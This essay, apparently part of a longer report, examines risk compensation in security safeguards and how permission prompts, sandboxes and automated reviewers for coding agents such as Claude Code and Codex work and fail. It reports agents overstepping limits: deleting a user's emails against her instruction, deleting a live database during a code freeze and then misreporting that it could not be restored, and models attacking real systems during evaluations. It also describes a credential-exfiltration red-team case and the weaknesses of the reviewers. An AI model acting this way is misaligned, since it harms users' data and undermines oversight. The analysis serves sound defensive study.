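The surveys on private browsing and VPNs measured what people believed and did not compare their behaviour with and without the protection. Such a comparison could also mislead, because people who want to do something risky may be more likely to switch the protection on. Someone who thinks private browsing blocks viruses might visit more dangerous sites, or might visit the same sites as before and wrongly feel safer. Hedlund's first condition predicts that the padlock changed behaviour very little, because people rarely looked at it.

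### More control, more disclosure

The clearest evidence that a protective feature can change behaviour comes from experiments on privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein distinguished control over releasing information from control over how others use it, which matters more once the information is out. They suspected that people who felt in control of the release would worry less about how the information was used, and so reveal more.

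In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions about themselves for what they believed would be a new campus networking site. They could skip any question. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The random choice took some control away from the students but halved the chance that anyone would see their answers.

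Students who were certain of publication answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, while those who faced the random choice answered 61.5%. Given the chance of publication, the first group could expect to reveal answers to about 81% of these questions and the second to about 31%. Most of that gap comes from the random choice itself, but the second group widened it by answering fewer questions.

Brandimarte and colleagues checked whether students put in less effort because their answers might never appear. They counted the words in answers to open-ended questions and found no significant difference between the groups. The gap in disclosure was also larger for intrusive questions than for harmless ones, which suggests that privacy was the reason. Still, the random choice of profiles might have seemed odd and made students suspicious of the site, rather than making them feel less in control.

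The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Some students read that only other students would see the site, and others read that faculty would see it too. When publication depended on the random choice, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty would see the site. When publication was certain, adding faculty made a smaller, barely detectable difference. Students who were certain of publication to both groups even reported less concern about privacy than students who faced the random choice and an audience of students alone.

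In the third experiment, the researchers added control over publication instead of removing it. They asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and said they would publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. A second group had to tick one box to allow publication of all their answers, and a third had a separate box for each question. A fourth group had the single box for their answers, plus boxes to allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, details that would make them easier to identify.

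Every box started empty, so students with boxes could answer the questions and still keep everything private, but they allowed the researchers to publish more than the group without boxes did. The group with a box for every question released the most. Everyone in the fourth group also agreed to publish all three personal details, and they were no less willing to release sensitive answers than students whose details would stay private.

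Brandimarte and colleagues thought that control worked by lowering people's concern about privacy. Their analysis suggests this is only a small part of the explanation, because adjusting for stated concern reduced the effect of the boxes by an eighth to a quarter. Ticking a box may also have felt like part of the task, or the boxes may have suggested that publication was normal.

These experiments measured what students disclosed, and the students did not choose their level of control, so careless students could not have chosen more of it. Brandimarte and colleagues compare the result to the Peltzman effect and repeat the claim that seat belts led to more pedestrian deaths, but the later studies of belt laws did not find such an increase. They also acknowledge that nobody could say whether a student had revealed too much. A student who released an answer may have been happy for others to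 read it.

Detailed permission settings for an agent could have a similar effect. A developer can choose exactly which folders an agent may read, but has less control over what it does with the contents. If choosing the folders feels like enough protection, the developer may include one that holds passwords. But a sandbox that also blocks network access limits where an agent can send a password, whereas the students' boxes did not limit what readers could do with the answers.

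### Fewer attacks, more misses

Protection can also make people worse at spotting danger by making it rarer, even if they don't feel safer. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. At 1%, each attack was significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the attack rate. Psychologists call this a prevalence effect, meaning people are more likely to miss something when it is rare.

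The researchers measured behaviour and set the attack rate themselves, so careless people choosing more protection cannot explain the result. However, each participant in the 1% condition saw only three attacks among 300 emails, and so had few chances to catch or miss one. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that as an email filter removes more attacks, the person using it becomes more likely to miss those that remain, which they called the prevalence paradox.

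The total harm can still fall. As an invented example, suppose an office worker without a filter would receive 1,000 attacks a year and miss 10% of them. Suppose also that the miss rate rises by 4.6 percentage points each time the number of attacks halves, a simple version of a logarithmic decline. The table compares this worker with an exceptionally careful one, who would miss only 1% without a filter.

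| Attacks removed by the filter | Attacks that reach the worker | Typical worker misses | Careful worker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| 50% | 500 | 73 (15%) | 28 (6%) |
| 95% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 10 (21%) |
| 99% | 10 | 4 (41%) | 3 (32%) |

With the 95% filter, the typical worker's miss rate triples, but successful attacks fall from 100 to 15. Without the prevalence effect, they would have fallen to five. The careful worker is worse off with the weak filter and needs one that removes more than 95% of attacks to be any safer. Either filter would still save reading time.

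A filter reduces successful attacks as long as it cuts the number of attacks by a larger factor than the worker's miss rate grows. If a filter removes 95% of attacks, a worker who used to miss more than 5% of them is safer even if they now miss every attack that gets through. This assumes that the remaining attacks do as much damage as the others. Real filters tend to remove the obvious attacks, and attackers can redesign their messages to get past them, so the remaining attacks may be harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity.

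An automated reviewer can strengthen or weaken the prevalence effect, depending on which commands it handles silently. Blocking dangerous commands and showing the developer the rest makes danger rarer among the commands the developer reads, while approving safe commands and asking about doubtful ones makes it more common. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer approves 950 harmless ones. The developer then reads only 50 commands, one of them dangerous, and should be more likely to catch it than if they had read all 1,000.

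### Practising on fake attacks

Because real phishing is rare, companies send their employees harmless imitations. An employee who clicks the link usually sees a page explaining the mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated attacks to more than 19,500 employees, whom they had randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none.

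The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7% lower than that of the untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked a link about resetting their email password, whereas about 31% clicked one about a change to the holiday policy. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to fail later, but this does not show that the lesson worked, because careful people may also be more likely to finish a lesson.

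In an earlier trial, published in 2022 as *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who saw a voluntary training page after clicking a simulated attack became more likely to fall for later ones. In a survey, some employees said that the page had made them feel safe or that the company was protecting them from bad emails. If that feeling caused the extra clicks, this would be risk compensation, but the survey alone cannot establish the cause.

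Both trials measured what people clicked, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained groups were more careless to begin with. The trials do not rule out that some kinds of training help. In a smaller field experiment with 400 employees, lessons about phishing helped, while general security training had no immediate effect. Regular reports about recent phishing incidents also helped at first, but their effect faded.

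Lain and colleagues had more success with a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept using it throughout the 15 months, and their reports were quick and accurate enough to help the company detect new attacks. If a security team acts on such reports, a few alert people are enough to protect everyone else. Felt and colleagues hoped that a knowledgeable minority of Android users would protect others in a similar way through app reviews.

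## 2025 to mid-2026: developers loosen the permissions of coding agents

Early coding agents asked permission before they acted, as Android apps did before installation. When Claude Code launched, it needed manual approval for nearly everything except reading files. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could read shell commands and recognize dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

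By the time automated reviewers became common in 2026, many developers had already stopped manually approving agents' actions for at least part of their work. To find out whether the reviewers made developers less careful, researchers have to compare later behaviour with these existing habits, not with the behaviour of an ideal developer who reads every command.

### What changes with experience

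Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user stops it.

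Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise agents by stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by approving every action. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one before it runs. On this view, users learn which tasks the agent does well and save their attention for the others. This is easier in software than in most work, because developers can test and review the agent's output before releasing it.

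Complacent users could produce the same figures, because an interruption shows that a user stopped the agent, but not how closely the user was watching. A user who comes back from lunch, finds the agent stuck and stops it raises the interruption rate without having monitored it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the five common reasons Anthropic listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

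Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. To reach 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February, the most experienced users had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have given the agent more freedom from the beginning. Auto-approval could then rise with experience partly because lighter users drop out of the comparison, even if nobody changes their habits.

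The 40% figure alone is not enough to establish complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard. A developer who auto-approves everything on a project that is easy to restore may be checking as much as they should. Researchers would also need to know how many dangerous actions new and experienced users faced and how many they stopped.

Anthropic thinks people give its agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions could be reasonable, since a better agent needs less help. But an agent can finish a task and still overreach, for example by using a password the developer never meant it to have, so a higher success rate does not prove that the agent needs less supervision.

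The longest turns also became longer. From October 2025 to January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The length rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that people's habits were changing as well as the technology. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

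Anthropic also looked at 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

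### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%, which it took as a sign that many people were approving prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that developers approve commands carelessly, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who read every prompt perfectly and refused only the dangerous command would approve 99.9% of them, more than real users do. At a 97% approval rate, people refuse 30 commands in every 1,000, and at most one of those refusals could have stopped the dangerous command. They must have refused the others for different reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous.

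The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become more tired of prompts, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The people answering prompts may also have changed, since some customers could switch to auto mode from March and stop seeing most prompts. Allow-rules should have lowered the rate.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Developers clearly still read some of what the agent shows them. A plan describes the whole task at a point when changing course is easy, whereas a prompt in the middle of a task may show only a line of code. However, someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how much less carefully people read commands.

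Reading a permission prompt carefully may not help if it omits information the developer needs to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A developer would have to read the script to make an informed choice, which takes much longer than reading the prompt.

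### Rules that remove the prompt

Approval rates exclude commands that run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of active users who had given the agent almost free use of the shell was therefore either 48%, which would be nearly everyone with a rule, or about 24%.

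Data from outside Anthropic fits the lower figure better. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had uploaded to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of these files, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 14.4% let it run any Node.js (JavaScript) program, and 2.6% let it open a shell and run anything. Even if no file contained more than one of these rules, less than a third of the files would contain any of them. The comparison is loose, since each file belongs to one project and a developer may have many projects.

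UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking and 19.7% let it send code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. Developers normally keep these settings files out of public projects, so those who published them may be less careful than most.

UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of security, but Claude Code encouraged some of this. When a user keeps approving similar commands, it offers to add a rule that may allow the command with any arguments. A developer who only wanted to stop answering the same question could accept a much wider permission than they needed.

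Some developers probably did not know how much they had allowed. The second most common permission in UpGuard's files, present in 29% of them, was for the "find" command. Developers mostly use it to search for files, but it can also run any other command on the files it finds. A developer who allowed it thinking it only searches has misjudged the risk rather than chosen to take more of it.

Anthropic also reported that in June, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who only stopped the prompts for one test command or tried bypass mode once, as well as people who use it every day. The 25% is a better measure of how often people worked with almost no checks.

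Anthropic had released auto mode to some customers in March, so none of the June figures show how people behaved before automated reviewers were available. Auto mode might have drawn people away from bypass mode, which would mean bypass mode was even more common before. Publicity about the new reviewer might instead have made people more relaxed about permissions in general. The usage study and UpGuard's files predate auto mode, so they are better evidence of what people did without it. But they don't show how developers behaved with no background safety tools at all, because Claude Code had offered a sandbox since October 2025.

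These habits affect the break-even calculation. The invented catch rates from earlier were 20% for a tired developer answering prompts and 80% for an automated reviewer.

| How the developer worked before | Catch rate before | Break-even exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 0% | 5 |
| A quarter of sessions in bypass mode, tired approval in the rest | 15% | 4.25 |
| Tired approval | 20% | 4 |
| Careful approval | 90% | 0.5 |

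The second row assumes that the agent attempts dangerous actions equally often in every session. For a developer who already worked in bypass mode, the reviewer would reduce total harm unless exposure grew at least fivefold. Switching to the reviewer would double the harm to a developer who had read every command carefully, even if exposure stayed the same.

If the share of users with allow-rules was already growing by one percentage point a week, it would grow by about 13 points in three months even without an automated reviewer. Someone who compared permissions before and after a company introduced a reviewer could mistake that growth for the reviewer's effect.

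### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

Companies first tried to reduce approval fatigue with sandboxes, where commands can run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% among the company's staff.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports a smaller effect. Its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland. The two figures measure different things, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. A third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. Betts and colleagues add that approval fatigue gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and have to switch between their prompts.

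If a sandbox mostly removes prompts for harmless commands, the prevalence effect suggests that developers should notice more of the dangerous commands in the prompts that remain. But a sandbox also lets some harmful commands run without a prompt, such as one that deletes work inside the project folder. Neither company reported whether people paid more attention to the remaining prompts.

A sandbox can protect users even when their judgement fails. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending stored credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repeated attempts. Because the request came from the user, a check based on the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak,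 whatever the user believed.

Boundaries like these are partly meant to let people supervise less. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container, an isolated environment in which Claude Code can run unattended. The company also writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. It says better safeguards and model training have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that a single failure could do more damage.

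People can bypass a sandbox when it gets in the way. Zhong and colleagues note that most coding agents either leave the sandbox off by default or offer to rerun a failed command outside it. They found cases where a sandbox blocked ordinary work such as building or testing a program, and they argue that repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox push users to switch it off entirely.

### Reports of damaged files

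Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report faults in software, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products, and 158 described confirmed harm. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet caused damage.

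In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show the action's real effect. Some reports had both causes, so problems with user approval contributed to 105 in total. Failures in the software around the model were more common, contributing to 218. For example, a product might stop the agent from deleting a file with its built-in tool but not with an ordinary shell command.

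The 80 reports do not show that auto-approval made damage more likely. They make up about 28% of all the reports, while in Anthropic's usage study between 20% and just over 40% of sessions were auto-approved, depending on the user's experience. Auto-approval would appear in many reports even if it had no effect, because it is common. Comparing these percentages can't show whether it affects the risk, because the reports cover many products, some describe weaknesses rather than accidents, and people may be less willing to report damage after switching off the approval prompts themselves.

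Of the reports that showed whether the user recovered what was lost, 40% involved some permanent loss. In one case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, then left it off for later jobs. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues think that users loosen permissions to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user reviews and accepts them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they became permanent. The file system protects work without a prompt for each command, but it can't undo a password leak, so the user must still give permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

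### Safeguards that people wrongly relied on

In several incidents, people relied on a safeguard that was missing or not enforced. These incidents do not show that the safeguard caused people to take more risk, because nobody knows what they would have done without it.

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting messages in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She had told it to "confirm before acting" on her email. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

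Her instruction resembled manual approval, but an instruction in the conversation only influences what the model tries to do, as Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains. A permission prompt comes from the program that runs the agent, which holds back the action until the user answers. Barrientos's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* attributes the failure to the loss of her instruction during compaction, when an agent shortens a long conversation to make room for more.

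Zhong and colleagues counted 56 similar reports, in which an agent failed to follow the user's instructions. In 28 of these, the instruction was lost during a long session, and in 38 the agent ignored it. Some reports involved both. A more obedient model would not fix the lost instructions, because it cannot follow text it no longer has.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and had won Yue's trust. Success on the test inbox could justify trust only under similar conditions. If that inbox was too small to make the agent shorten its conversation history, even months of success would not have revealed this fault.

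An earlier case involved Replit, whose agent builds software for customers. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but that he recovered it himself. The product did not enforce the freeze, which was only a request to the agent.

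Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones, which protects customers even when the agent ignores an instruction. It also improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to Tom's Hardware, it promised to enforce the code freeze as well.

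A safeguard can also start too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project's folder before it starts working there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the simplest one, the program read the project's settings first, so a command an attacker hid in them could run while the user was still deciding. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the answer.

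Specialists made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises meant to be cut off from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the protections against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products, so the missing isolation mattered more than it would have in ordinary use.

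The company had used an AI agent to search for tests that might have had internet access, but the search missed some. In August, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it concluded instead that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The open connection made the break-ins possible, but a more careful model would have stopped. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without the usual protections.

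## March to October 2026: automated reviewers replace permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, an automated reviewer for Claude Code that gave developers tired of permission prompts an alternative to bypass mode. It was a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on themselves. OpenAI added its own reviewer, Auto-review, to Codex in late April. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent prompts and full access, and that frustration with the prompts was creating risks.

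### From an option to a default

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic previews auto mode on the Team plan |
| April | OpenAI releases Auto-review as a setting in Codex |
| July | Claude Code users on cloud services no longer need a special option to make auto mode available |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| By mid-October | The same default applies to Enterprise customers and on cloud services |
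| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps will follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

The July change applied to people who use Claude through companies such as Amazon and Google, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). Hall reported the August change in *PSA* (2026) the day it took effect. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once if they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra computing the reviewer needs.

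Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, describes choosing to move all work into auto mode in June. Vonk saw the August change differently, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about the question. This difference also matters for research, because people who switched auto mode on in March may already have wanted to give their agents more freedom. Enterprise customers got the default some weeks after the August change, so researchers could compare them with the August group during the gap, much as Cohen and Einav used the dates of seat belt laws.

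In late November, auto mode was still the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. According to Anthropic's documentation, manual approval is the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and for scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present. In those scripts, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. Codex users or their administrators still have to select Auto-review, according to OpenAI's documentation.

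### How auto mode judges one action

Claude Code checks each action in a series of steps and stops at the first one that decides the outcome. It starts with the user's own rules, which can include allow rules, deny rules that block an action, and ask rules that bring up a permission prompt even in auto mode. A built-in list also allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files.

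Next, Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control, the system that records each change to the code. But edits to a few sensitive places, such as the project's version history, the files that run when a shell starts, and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even if an allow-rule covers them.

The classifier also checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services. Its quick first stage outputs only yes or no, and a slower second stage re-examines flagged actions using the same material. This saves money because most actions clear the first stage. The second stage removes many false alarms, but Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

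The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands, and the project's standing instructions. The original design hid the agent's explanations from it, and also hid the results of the commands, because those results can include a web page or file in which an attacker has planted instructions. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

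Without the results, the classifier cannot determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up. But when Anthropic's engineers included the results and the agent's messages, the classifier became worse at recognising overreach. They also tried showing it only the commands, which made it miss fewer dangerous actions but block things that users had plainly asked for.

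By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more facts about the project. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code now checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can also factor in whether code is going to a public or private destination.

### What counts as permission

The classifier's hardest task is deciding what the user has authorised. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it does not give the agent permission to make changes.

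Anthropic's configuration guide describes four levels of rules. Hard denials come first, and nothing the user says can override them. Ordinary block rules come next, followed by exceptions to those rules. At the fourth level, an explicit request from the user can override an ordinary block if it describes the exact action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. An approval normally covers one action.

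In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. Barrientos blamed the same kind of loss for the deletion of Summer Yue's email. Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

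### "Clean up old branches", step by step

Suppose the developer from the earlier example asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent first lists the branches on the team's server. Listing them changes nothing, so Claude Code allows it without consulting the classifier. The agent then selects the branches whose names match a pattern and issues a command to delete them.

Claude Code first compares the command with the developer's rules. Git, the version-control program, deletes branches on a server with a form of its "push" command, so if the developer had previously allowed every push, the deletion would run at this point without the classifier checking it. A developer can prevent this with a setting that suspends all allow-rules for shell commands while auto mode is on.

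No such rule exists here, and deleting branches on a server is not an edit to a project file, so the command goes to the classifier. The first stage is likely to flag it. The second stage finds that the agent did not create these branches and that no exception applies. It then checks the request for permission. The request doesn't name the server or any particular branch, so the second stage blocks the command.

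The agent is told that its command was blocked and, in most sessions, which rule the command matched. It is also told to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. If it then tries a command on the local branches, as in the earlier example, that command goes through the same steps.

If the developer did want the remote branches deleted, they can tell the agent so and name the branches. "You can delete branches" would be too vague to clear the block. They can also open a list of blocked actions and tell the agent to retry the deletion.

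If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This is meant to stop an agent from repeatedly trying to do something the user would not want. In March, Claude Code shut down an agent that reached either limit when nobody was there to answer the prompt. By late November, it still blocked the action but let the agent continue.

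An agent can also delegate the branch work to a second agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instruction looks like a user's request to the subagent, so an unauthorised task could seem authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, then each action the subagent takes, and finally the subagent's work as a whole.

### Codex reviews only at the boundary

In Codex, deleting branches on a server requires network access, so the agent has to ask to cross the sandbox boundary, and a second Codex agent judges the request. The second agent also judges requests to edit files outside the permitted folders, visit a new website or use certain connected apps. Codex still asks the user before operating a desktop app directly.

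OpenAI gives its reviewer more to read than Anthropic does. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The extra context should help with the "job abc123" problem, since the reviewer may see where the name came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's arguments and to text from outside. Showing less worked better in Anthropic's tests, but those used Anthropic's own classifier and test cases, so the best choice for Codex could be different.

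Trębacz and colleagues justify using a second agent as a reviewer by pointing out that the main agent's training rewards it for finishing tasks, so it may treat a permission boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the main agent why and instructs it to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. Claude Code is more lenient here because it goes back to permission prompts and lets the user decide.

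Codex and Claude Code differ mainly in how they handle commands that act inside the project. Codex runs a command that overwrites a file in the permitted folder without sending it to the reviewer. Claude Code sends most shell commands to its classifier wherever they act, and by default the classifier blocks several that would discard unsaved work. Codex has the advantage when a model misjudges a routine command, because a command that stays in the sandbox cannot reach the team's server. Claude Code users can get a similar limit by turning on its sandbox alongside auto mode.

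OpenAI combines several safeguards for its own staff. In the setup OpenAI (2026) described in May, administrators decide which network destinations Codex may reach, and Codex needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also logs its actions so that the security team can investigate them. OpenAI also uses sandboxing and Auto-review together for agents that run continuously. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), a Japanese-language account of the Codex sandbox published in November, describes user-controlled limits on files and the network as part of the company's layered approach to safety.

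### What users notice and what limits the agent

Claude Code shows users the agent's commands, sometimes folded into a line such as "Ran 3 shell commands", but shows no notice when the classifier approves them. When the classifier blocks a command, a short notice gives the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". To read the blocked command, the user has to open the list of blocked actions or find it in the conversation. According to *Auto Mode*, an online guide to the feature, blocked commands failed silently in early versions.

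Some features restrict the agent, while others mainly remind users that the reviewer exists.

| Feature of auto mode | Does it limit the agent? | Does the user notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| First-session notice and status bar | No | Yes |
| Notice of a blocked action | No, it only reports the block | Yes, after a block |
| Suspension of very broad allow-rules | Yes | Probably not much, because the settings file stays the same |
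| Hard denials | Yes, even if the user asks for the action | Only when one applies |
| Return to manual approval after repeated blocks | Yes | Yes, because prompts come back |
| Question about the first file read outside the project | Only if the user refuses | Yes, usually once |

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow-rules, such as those that let the agent run any shell command or any Python program, because the riskiest commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. For a developer who had allowed all Python programs, auto mode can therefore be stricter than manual approval. The broad rule takes effect again as soon as the developer leaves auto mode. Few people will notice the suspension, so by Hedlund's first condition they are unlikely to compensate for it.

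Hard denials block actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, a deliberate decision that gives them a reason to think about the risk. Companies can add their own hard denials.

These features limit what an agent does with its access, but they do little to stop a developer from giving it more. Blocks can even lead to wider permissions, because after several of them Claude Code may offer to "teach" auto mode about the developer's environment by drafting a list of places to trust. This can be sensible, since the classifier initially trusts only the project and its usual servers, and so blocks some ordinary work. The same setup process also offers to delete rules that auto-approve destructive commands.

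The program encourages people to use auto mode in other ways. Under manual approval, a prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When a user approves a plan, the first option on the menu is usually to carry it out in auto mode. Developers may pick these options just to get on with the work, so their choice is weak evidence that the reviewer made them feel safer.

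A developer's personal exceptions can override a company's ordinary block rules, but not deny rules that its administrators set centrally.

Anthropic has also tightened some of the built-in rules and loosened others. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates*, reported new blocks in June on commands that destroy code history or computing infrastructure. In March the classifier blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but by late November it allowed them by default, while still checking their contents. According to Anthropic's changelog, in November Claude Code in auto mode also began to switch on mods, which are extensions the agent writes for itself, without asking the user. The classifier still reviews the agent's changes to the folder where mods are saved.

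Allowing ordinary pushes may just have removed needless interruptions, since many small teams work on the main branch all the time. But a user who never opened the settings would have had an agent that could do more in November than in March.

### When to keep reviewing by hand

When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on developers' own machines, it advised only that they review high-stakes changes by hand. Its documentation likewise recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, and warns against using it in place of review for sensitive operations.

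OpenAI's advice focuses more on configuring the sandbox than on manual review. If Auto-review has to check too many harmless actions, OpenAI suggests allowing the specific folders or commands the agent needs instead of repeatedly approving the same requests. It also tells companies to keep monitoring their agents because the reviewer can make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

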